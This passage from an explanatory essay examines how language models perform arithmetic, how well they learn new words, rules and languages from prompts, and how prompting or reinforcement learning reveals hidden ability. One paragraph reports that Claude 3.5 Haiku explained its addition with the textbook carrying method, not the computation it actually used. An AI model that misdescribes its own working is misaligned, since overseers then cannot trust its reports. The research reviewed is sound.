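All four models also predate reasoning models, so Wu and colleagues' scores are a poor guide to what models in 2026 can do.

### Numbers as tokens

GPT-3's tokenizer made arithmetic harder in a way unrelated to reasoning. It gives common numbers their own token, as it does common words, and splits others into pieces. Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that many three-digit numbers have their own token and others don't, with no clear pattern, so 710 might be one token and 711 two. Four-digit numbers split in several different ways. To add them, GPT-3 had to learn which digits each token stands for and how to line the tokens up, and the right alignment changed from one number to the next.

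GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divide numbers more regularly than GPT-3, but still not in the best way for addition. They split a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, changes the groups to 8, 302 and 080. Singh and Strouse tested both formats on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight examples in the prompt. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

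Commas might help only because they are common in text, so the researchers tried other separators, such as the # in 8#302#080, which worked about as well. Separators that kept the left-to-right groups of digits didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from extra tokens giving the model more time to compute either.

The problem with grouping from the left is that digits with the same place value can end up in different tokens. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator built into a language model, explains this for Llama 3.1, which groups digits in the same way. The fourth digit from the left is always in the second token, but the token that holds the hundreds digit depends on the number's length.

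GPT-3.5's mistakes fit this explanation. When the answer had the same number of digits as one of the numbers being added, the model did about equally well with and without commas. When the answer was longer than both numbers, accuracy without commas dropped to 8%. In nearly all the failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. Singh and Strouse see such a regular error as a sign of an underlying algorithm, since a model that guessed from similar sums would make more varied mistakes.

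This could also partly explain why GPT-3 subtracted three-digit numbers better than it added them. About half of all three-digit sums reach 1,000, while a subtraction never needs a fourth digit. Early users of GPT-3 reported that writing numbers with commas improved its arithmetic several-fold. So the published scores for four and five digits probably understate how well it could calculate, and some of the steep fall in accuracy on longer numbers is due to the input format.

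*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists irregular tokens first among four causes of models' trouble with numbers. The others are how models encode position, how they represent numbers internally, and the mix of training text. The first cause applies better to GPT-3 than to many of its successors, because by 2023 PaLM and LLaMA gave every digit its own token. The paper also mentions a difficulty that regular tokens don't remove, which is that a language model writes from left to right, while people add from right to left. For example, 4567 + 5432 is 9999 but 4567 + 5433 is 10000, so the model has to take account of the last column before it can write the first digit.

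### How later models add

OpenAI never published GPT-3's parameters, so researchers can't examine its internals, but they have examined those of smaller public models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia and two sizes of Llama 3. They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token, and put no solved examples in the prompt.

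To find the parts of the network that matter, they first replaced the output of one part at a time with its output on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the later layers build up the answer. In each of these layers, about 200 neurons (single units of the network), or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the result.

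Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range slightly more probable. Others respond to one of the numbers in the question, or to a pattern that both numbers share. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the probability of 158, and together they make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

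This partly contradicts one of the optimists' arguments from 2020, that with enough sums in the training data, one general procedure would be easier to learn than a growing table. These models did more than memorize a table, since their patterns also apply to sums they have never seen, but they learned a large collection of partial rules instead of one general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues also found no sign that the rules were temporary. The same mechanism already explained most of the models' accuracy early in training.

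*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that models of similar size use a tidier mechanism, in which they represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them by combining the angles. On a circle with ten steps of 36 degrees, 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The rest of the answer comes from circles with other numbers of steps and a rough estimate of size.

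The two accounts may describe the same thing at different levels, because a neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be responding to a position on the ten-step circle. Nikankin and colleagues similarly regard the periodic patterns of this kind found in earlier work as one part of a more complex mechanism.

Lindsey and others (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out the last digit, and the model combines the two to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer was the textbook method of carrying the one. That explanation apparently came from what people write about addition, not from the model's own computation.

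If GPT-3 worked like this too, it missed carries because its estimate of the sum's size was off by ten, even though it got the last digit right. The mechanism is real computation and gives correct answers to new sums, but it is specific to arithmetic and comes from pretraining. Nikankin and colleagues observed it with no examples in the prompt. GPT-3's sums are therefore better evidence that predicting text can produce skills nobody designed than that GPT-3 could learn new skills from a prompt.

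These studies all concern short sums that a model answers without writing out any working, as GPT-3 had to. A model that writes out its working can add the digits from right to left, carrying as it goes. In one case reported in the blog post *Detailed Scratchpad Prompting*, GPT-4 correctly added a 14-digit number to a 19-digit one this way, after two worked examples with numbers of at most three digits. Reasoning models now write out such steps without being shown how, and many systems can run a calculator program instead. By 2026, a long sum tests a model's abilities only if the tester forbids both written working and calculators.

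## Invented words, scrambled letters and unfamiliar languages as tests of learning

GPT-3's training text contained many sums and French sentences. A task absent from that text is a better test of learning, because the model can't simply locate a task it stored during training. Even an unusual task may be only partly new, as addition in base 9 was to GPT-4.

A task can be new in different ways:

- It can have new content. The prompt supplies a word or fact, and the model uses it in a familiar way. Someone who reads that a "blick" is a kind of spoon knows at once that it can stir tea.
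- It can be a new combination of known skills. Huang and colleagues give the example of a packing robot that can already grasp every part but needs a demonstration to learn the order.
- It can follow a new rule. In a made-up language, for instance, every verb might begin with the last letter of the noun before it.

The difference between a new combination and a new rule is one of degree, because any rule a person can state breaks down into familiar steps, such as copying a letter. But working out an unfamiliar rule is much stronger evidence of general ability than using a new word for a familiar object, such as a spoon.

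### Scrambled letters

Brown and colleagues devised five types of word puzzle that they thought were unlikely to appear in the training text. GPT-3 had to recover common English words of 5 to 14 letters from distorted spellings. The table shows each distortion applied to "blanket" and the percentage of words that GPT-3 recovered.

| Distortion | Result | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
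|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted | b.l!a/n k-e?t | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Middle scrambled, two letters kept at each end | blnkaet | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Letters cycled | etblank | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Middle scrambled, one letter kept at each end | bnekalt | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Letters reversed | teknalb | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

GPT-3 could hardly do any of these tasks without examples. Brown and colleagues concluded that it "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", though they couldn't rule out similar material in the training text. When they searched the training text for the anagrams and reversed words, they mostly found trivial matches such as "kayak = kayak".

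But a low score without examples doesn't prove that GPT-3 lacks the skill. Writing about the arithmetic tests, nostalgebraist distinguished "knowing how to do it" from "knowing we are doing it right now". GPT-3 may already have been able to repair damaged words, which helps in predicting web text full of typing errors, and may have needed the examples only to identify the kind of repair the user wanted.

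The scores give this objection some support. One example can show what the distortion looks like, but it can't teach anyone to solve anagrams. Yet on the four puzzles that GPT-3 could do at all, its score with one example was already 57 to 68% of its score with a hundred. (The paper describes one-shot performance as lower "by half or more", but its table shows drops of 32 to 43%.)

GPT-3 also did better when more of the original spelling survived. Inserting symbols leaves all the letters in order, and cycling them leaves long runs intact, while reversal breaks up every run. Reversal is one of the simplest of the five rules, and it always has one right answer, which isn't true of cycling or the anagrams. A model that could learn any simple rule from examples should have done well on it, but even a hundred examples didn't help. This looks more like a skill at repairing words than an ability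 to learn new rules.

The comparison is hard to interpret because GPT-3 received words as tokens, which are chunks of several letters. It may have recognised the reversal rule but been unable to carry it out. The anagrams posed the same obstacle, though, and GPT-3 still solved some of them.

On the other four puzzles, the examples after the first added 6 to 22 points to GPT-3's score, but the scores can't show whether it got better at identifying the distortion or at undoing it.

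### Words with invented meanings

Brown and colleagues also gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use each word in a sentence. One definition was "To do a 'farduddle' means to jump up and down really fast". GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a girl who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles".

The published test had only six words, and a person wrote the first sentence to show GPT-3 what to do. Brown and colleagues judged the other five sentences to be correct or at least plausible, and said they didn't retry any prompts or leave any out. They gave no score and no comparison with smaller models. Nostalgebraist found this test "more remarkable than most of the others", because linguists use similar ones with children and earlier language models had struggled with them. He couldn't understand why the paper carefully measured about 40 less interesting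 tasks but treated this one as a sideshow.

The test was also easy to pass. When the prompt defined a "Burringo" as a car with very fast acceleration, GPT-3 wrote that the narrator's father drives one to work every day. A model that used only the word "car" from the definition could have written the same sentence.

*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) is a version of the invented-word test with right and wrong answers. It adapts pronoun puzzles in which a single word determines the answer. In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. "They" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. *WinoDict* replaces the deciding word with an invented one and supplies a definition. For example, "feared" becomes "plested", and the model is told that to plest is to be scared of something. The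 model then has to choose which group "they" refers to.

These are the percentages correct on the easier of WinoDict's two sets of puzzles, where guessing would give 50:

| | Invented word, no examples | Invented word, five examples | Original word, no examples | Original word, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest version | 51.9 | 50.2 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3, largest version | 60.3 | 72.9 | 88.3 | 91.1 |
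| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 59.2 | 59.1 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 65.9 | 78.6 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| People | 91.7 | | 96.5 | |

The large models learned something from the definitions, because the largest PaLM scored 52% without one, about the same as guessing. But they learned less than people do. If GPT-3 guessed whenever it didn't know, its scores with five examples mean that it solved 82% of the puzzles with the original words and 46% with the invented ones. The share it solved fell by nearly half when it had to learn the meaning of one word from the prompt.

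The examples in the prompt came from other puzzles, so they couldn't explain the invented word. They still raised GPT-3's score by almost 13 points with invented words, compared with 3 points with the original words. They probably helped GPT-3 recognize the task by showing it how to use the definition, which supplied the new word's meaning.

Eisenschlos and colleagues point out that a model might treat the definition as a crossword clue, work out that "plest" means "fear", and solve the original puzzle. They wrote twenty more puzzles about meanings that English has no single word for, such as wearing a garment for the first time (*estrenar* in Spanish). GPT-3 scored 68% on these and PaLM 76%, close to their scores on the main test. This is some evidence against that explanation, but with only twenty puzzles, one answer changes a score by five percentage points.

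The scores in the table may also overstate the models' ability. The testers put the definition after the sentence and checked which group made everything that followed, including the definition, more probable. When they put the definition first, the usual order for someone learning a word and then using it, PaLM's score fell from 78.6% to 72.2%.

### Learning words from use

People learn most words by meeting them in sentences rather than by reading definitions. A small network can learn to do this too if its training focuses on it. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on two datasets, one of speech to children and one that included children's books and Wikipedia. Each had fewer than 8 million tokens, roughly what a child might hear in a year. The training was deliberate meta-learning, in which many sequences consisted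 of five sentences that shared a word, with a placeholder in its place.

They then tested the networks on words they had removed from the rest of the training text. Each network saw four sentences for each of four such words and had to decide which word belonged in another sentence, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy was 72% for words from the child-directed speech and 77% for words from the mixture. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on far more text, scored 71% and 78%.

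A large model's success on this test is weak evidence of general ability, because a model trained narrowly on little text can also succeed. The test may also require little understanding of the new word, since a sentence about a mountain is likely to belong with sentences about snow. Llama had a further advantage because it had already been trained on words like "ski" and could have identified one from its context, whereas the small networks had no previously learned word to match to the new one.

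Words that people coined after a model's training avoid that problem. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 recent Korean words, dated each one, and tested 21 models. They asked for a definition, first from the word alone and then with one sentence that used it. In another test, the model had to choose which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence. These are the percentages correct for words newer than each model's training data:

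| Model | Defined from the word alone | Defined with one sentence | Chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.1 | 5.3 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 | 31.6 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 49.4 | 92.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.2 | 41.8 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.5 | 41.5 | 100.0 |

Newer models are generally far better than GPT-3.5 at inferring a word's meaning from a single sentence. The comparison is rough, because each model was tested on different words, and few of the words are recent enough to be new to GPT-5.6 Sol. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that models can infer a word's meaning from one use. That is generous, given that the 13 commercial models correctly defined only 31% of the newer words on average. But the score counts only exact definitions, and one sentence often doesn't give enough information to determine a word's exact meaning. Without a score for Korean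 speakers who hadn't seen the words before, it's hard to judge how good 31% is.

Many of the words were also partly guessable, since Korean speakers often make new words by joining or shortening old ones. The words were therefore new combinations of old parts as well as new content, which helps explain how models could define some of them without seeing them in a sentence.

Placing an invented word in a familiar class is much easier than defining it. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with 40 invented verbs, half describing transfers of possession and half describing ways of moving something along. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4-Flash and the older GPT-4o-mini all classified every verb correctly from the sentences around it.

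### Alphabets in a new order

The letter puzzles that Melanie Mitchell tried on GPT-3 in 2020 come closer to testing whether a model can work out a rule. For example, if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become? Most people say ijkm. Researchers call these tests zero-shot because the prompt includes no solved puzzle, but each puzzle contains one example of the change the solver has to work out and apply.

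For *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu wrote a large set of such puzzles and gave them to text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback. Some puzzles had complications, such as doubled letters or a reversed order. The model did better on average than 57 university students, and it tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle as they did. It also beat students on a new test that involved completing a grid of digits. The researchers concluded that models like GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogy problems without being trained for them.

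In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that letter puzzles appear on the web, so the model might have practised them. They changed the order of the alphabet and told the solver the new order. With an invented alphabet, a puzzle of this kind would look like this:

```
alphabet: q m d x p r k b ...
q m d x → q m d p
d x p r → ?
```

The answer is d x p k, because k follows r in this alphabet. A solver that falls back on the usual alphabet would answer d x p s.

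Hodel and West also made the changes two letters long instead of one. With both alterations, the same version of GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in four of the six types, while 121 students did about as well as on the originals. The model handled the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, which didn't require it to supply a letter missing from the puzzle.

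In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet and also made alphabets out of symbols. On puzzles without complications, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed about the same from one alphabet to another, while the models' fell, most of all with symbols. People's lead was much smaller on harder puzzles. With three complications, they scored 26% and GPT-4 20%.

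On the digit grids, GPT-4 could handle unfamiliar symbols but not an unfamiliar layout. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its score, but moving the blank from the last cell to a random one lowered it from 81% to 48%. People did slightly better with the moved blank.

Adults may simply be good at this sort of puzzle, so Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, also tested children aged seven to nine. They used simple puzzles in three alphabets. The percentages correct were:

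| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with the Latin alphabet and much worse with symbols. If it had been applying a general idea of "the next item in the list", the choice of alphabet should have mattered less.

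In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models might understand the puzzles but fail at counting. To find the letter two places after r in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to keep track of positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. The researchers gave reordered-alphabet puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to, and scored about as well as people.

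This shows that GPT-4 could work out the rule, since the code only found positions. It doesn't show that counting was the only problem. Without code, GPT-4 was told to give just the answer, while with code it usually reasoned in writing first, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. Stevenson and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 could name the letters before and after a given one about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the puzzles fell from 68% to 46%.

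The altered-alphabet problems use a familiar rule, "take the next letter", and the prompt supplies the new order. The models failed to combine a known skill with new content, a more basic weakness than failing to discover something unfamiliar. However, the tests mostly required an immediate answer. Stevenson and colleagues, for example, limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room to write out intermediate steps. None of these studies included a reasoning model.

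### A new language in the prompt

Learning a whole language means learning new words, new combinations and new rules together. Amanda Askell's invented language Roish, from the essays that Zimmermann and colleagues collected, was an early attempt at such a test. But she wrote that GPT-3 had "clearly seen enough of these kinds of patterns to identify the rule", so the kind of rule was familiar even though the language was new.

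Tanzer and others (2023) ran a much larger test with a real language, in which models translated between English and Kalamang, an Indonesian language with very few speakers, using a grammar book in the prompt. A grammar book explains the rules and gives example sentences with English translations, so the next step was to find out which of these the models used.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) compared giving a model the whole book with giving it only the book's translated sentences or only its explanations. Most of the benefit came from the translated sentences. In one example, the model correctly produced "two" and "are" when given only the translated sentences, but produced "is" when given the whole book.

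Other cases were less clear. With one sentence, about coconut leaves, the model came closest to translating "coconut leaves" when it had only the example sentences, but then missed "one hundred", which it got right with only the explanations. Its translation was worst when it had the whole book. The researchers could judge only translations into English this way, because none of them spoke Kalamang.

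The result shows that the models got little from reading grammar rules explained in words, though a human student would expect such explanations to help. The models still seem to have learned some of Kalamang's grammar along with its vocabulary. The paper attributes some of the correct grammar in their translations to the example sentences.

Comparing Kalamang with French gives more support to the idea that models learn from examples. In Reynolds and McDonell's French test, labelling the two languages could replace the examples because the model could already translate. Labels could not replace the examples for Kalamang, because the model had to get the meanings of the words from the prompt, and it found most of what it could use in the translated sentences.

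## Hidden ability: what prompting shows and fails to show

In the GPT-3 paper, the model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Gwern later reported that better prompts raised its score above 70%. If he was right, GPT-3 could already do the task fairly well, and the published score mostly reflected a poor prompt.

Elicitation means finding the prompt, extra training or tools that make a model show an ability it has. A capability overhang is ability that a model already has but that its users haven't yet brought out. The argument for expecting one has four steps:

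1. The same fixed model can do far better with a better prompt.
2. So a failed prompt doesn't show that the ability is absent.
3. So a measured score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.
4. So models may already be more capable than anyone knows.

Gwern wrote in 2020 that sampling (generating text from a model) can prove that the model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it. He compared this to a child's IQ test, because a child is unlikely to do well by accident but can easily do badly on purpose.

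Failed prompts are evidence that a model lacks an ability, though they don't prove it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and that each sensible prompt would bring it out half the time if it were there. After five failures in a row, that chance falls to about 3%. This calculation assumes that the prompts fail independently, which they often don't. If they all require an immediate answer to a problem that takes several steps, they may all fail for the same reason.

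Testers can also look at the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. Gwern did this for parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. GPT-3 assigned the two answers almost exactly equal probability, however many examples he added. This is stronger evidence of a missing ability than a wrong answer would be, although a different kind of prompt might still have worked.

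The third step holds only if nothing inflates the score. Lucky guesses, contamination and a prompt chosen because it worked on the test questions can all inflate it.

On the task-location reading, examples mainly tell GPT-3 which task is meant. If so, the model had the ability before it saw the prompt, and an unclear prompt hides part of it. People who doubt that GPT-3 learned much from its examples therefore have more reason than others to think that its scores understated its ability. Nost held both views and gave another reason why prompting would understate ability. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text as its writer would, including the writer's mistakes, so a prompt that seems to come from someone bad at arithmetic should lead the model to give wrong answers.

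### An overhang of money and hardware

In July 2020, Andy Jones used "overhang" in a different sense in his LessWrong post *Are we in an AI overhang?* He worried that people already had the means to build a far more powerful system and hadn't noticed. He meant the money and hardware available for models that nobody had trained yet, while a capability overhang is unused ability in existing models.

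Jones put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so $1 billion for a model 100 times larger seemed plausible. He expected GPT-3 to lead companies like Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger, "with timelines measured in months".

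Nine months later, nobody had announced a project close to that size. Jones called his own post "shrill" and wrote that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still thought there was a substantial chance of a 10-fold increase within 18 months, the longest period he thought "months" could cover, but considered a 100-fold increase very unlikely. He still believed the money existed, but convincing the people who controlled it had been much harder than he expected. The failed prediction isn't evidence against a capability overhang, because it depended on what companies would spend.

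### One sentence in the prompt

The best-known evidence for the first step of the argument comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). Kojima, Gu and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 arithmetic word problems and began its answer with "Let's think step by step." The model then wrote out its reasoning, and they used a second prompt to get the final answer. Adding that one sentence raised accuracy on a problem set called MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%.

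They tried 16 openings on MultiArith. These are some of the results:

| Opening of the answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| No added opening | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

Ordinary few-shot prompting would have missed most of this ability. The model scored 33.8% with eight solved examples that gave only the answers, and 93.0% when the examples included the working. The pattern was similar on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 10.4% with no examples, 15.6% with eight answers, 40.7% with the sentence and 48.7% with eight worked solutions.

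This model came after the GPT-3 of 2020, and OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. But adding the sentence also raised the MultiArith score of PaLM, which had no such training, from 25.5% to 66.1%. The largest version of the original GPT-3 improved too, while small models gained little.

How much of this ability was hidden depends on what counts as having it. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out its steps gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. Similarly, someone who can do long division on paper may be unable to do it in their head. Both scores can be accurate, since the model got 17.7% without written steps and 78.7% with them. A tester would be wrong to treat the lower score as a limit on what the model can do when it writes out its steps.

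Some of the other gains had more to do with the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sentence appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below chance, which suggests that the model often wasn't giving a usable answer. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer in different words, the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it, so the better prompt had only brought out the ability to answer yes or no.

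### A model 500 times smaller

Nost compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large to show how much ability few-shot prompting might hide. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, although GPT-3 is about 500 times larger. Nost concluded that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores could show, or the increase in size had added hardly any intelligence. He wrote that no one knows which is true, and that no amount of prompting can settle it.

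A third possibility is that fine-tuning gave BERT-Large abilities it didn't get from pretraining. On SuperGLUE, it had far more labelled examples than GPT-3 did. Nost replied that the difference was often much smaller. Some benchmarks give fine-tuned models only a few hundred examples, and BERT can do well with 10 to 100 if trained carefully enough.

In November 2021 he added that he had been wrong to say "no one knows." P-tuning, which uses training to find a good prompt, had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. This is good evidence that ordinary prompts had failed to show some of the ability of the smaller GPT models. He knew of no similar result for a model as large as GPT-3, so it was still unknown how much of GPT-3's ability ordinary prompts failed to show.

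### Gains without retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put many such improvements on one scale. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with some technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ to match it. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is

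C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much on that benchmark as five times the training would have. Most of the reviewed techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. When a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | What it adds to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 on SuperGLUE, less elsewhere | Solved examples |
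| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | Written working |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | A calculator, a search engine and other tools |
| Choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | A trained checker and 200 times the running cost |
| Learning from a larger model | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | The larger model's explanations |

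Of these gains, which are often cited as evidence of hidden ability, only those in the first two rows come close to showing it. In the third row, the calculator does the arithmetic, and in the last row, the explanations may contain information the smaller model lacked. Even few-shot prompting is evidence of hidden ability only to the extent that the examples help the model identify a task it can already do, rather than teach it the task.

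Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments. They mostly calculated minimum values and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also usually narrow, whereas more training improves a model across many tasks.

Whether an ability was hidden or added matters less for safety testing. If cheap techniques can make a released model much more capable, a test before release will understate what people can later do with it. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers begin protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous.

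### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The same question came up in 2025 about reasoning models. Developers have a pretrained model, called the base model, write many solutions to problems with known answers. A program checks the final answers, and further training makes the solutions with correct answers more probable. This form of reinforcement learning greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. It may teach the model new ways to reason, or it may get the model to use its existing abilities more reliably.

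Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Take a test with two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 5%. The trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Their average scores are:

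| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On one set of competition problems, training raised the single-attempt score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. Given many attempts at the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise scores at every k.

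If this is right, base models have a large overhang, since 69% is almost seven times 10%. But pass@256 counts a problem as solved if just one of 256 answers is correct, so someone still has to pick out the right one. In programming, running the code against tests can do that. For a mathematics problem with no answer key, having 256 answers may be little better than having one.

The main reply is that pass@k rewards lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if the answer is right and another language model judges the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter base model did better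 than the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on a fifth, which contained many physics problems.

To check for lucky answers, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid argument for five of the base model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. These samples are tiny, and their programming results are better evidence against luck. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and base models overtook trained ones on programming too.

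Wen and colleagues also proved, under simple assumptions, that rewarding a model only for right answers makes correct reasoning more common, because correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. But a base model has to produce some correct reasoning before training can reward it, so the theorem is compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues claim.

Later experiments show that some models need very little prompting to perform better. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning had raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the trained model usually began its answers with "Alright". When the researchers made the base model begin with that word and write the rest itself, it scored 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The word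 gives no information about the problem. It may work by task location, making the answer look like the start of a kind of text in which people reason carefully.

In another test, the base model wrote the solution, but the trained model chose the next token wherever their first choices differed. The trained model's choices recovered 90.5% of the gain. They covered only about 4% of positions, but the solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so there were about 250 of these choices in each. Using the base model's own first choice at those positions instead gave a score of only 14.7%. Most of the skill was in the base model, but reinforcement learning had supplied the skill of choosing well at those 250 points.

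*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the most likely token, but got right afterwards. The base model solved each problem within 64 attempts, and about 24% of its individual attempts were correct. In a separate, longer training run, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% even when the score ignored formatting, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

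Combinations of skills are the most promising place to look for new ability. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and puzzles that needed forms of solution they hadn't seen. In *Select and Improve* (2026), training extended a model's ability to chain calculations from two parts to between three and five, but only if the model had already seen two-part examples. Without them it didn't improve, even though it had each separate skill. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.

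Reinforcement learning may add more to a model's abilities when the model can use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained agent solved 81 of 100 problems in one category within 64 attempts each, compared with 77 for the base agent. The difference is small, and results did not change on a mathematics test without tools.

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the effect of training depends on how close a task is to the base model's limit. Training makes success more reliable on tasks the model already sometimes solves, and it may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit. This fits the experiments reasonably well, but most of them used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and they can't show what training on a much larger scale adds to the leading commercial models.

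### Limits on the search

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, given an astronomically large number of attempts, even randomly chosen tokens would include a correct solution. With GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the chance of producing a particular 100-token solution at random is about one in 10⁴⁷⁰. If unlimited attempts were allowed, a random-token generator would count as able to prove any theorem that has a written proof, and no experiment could show that an ability is missing.

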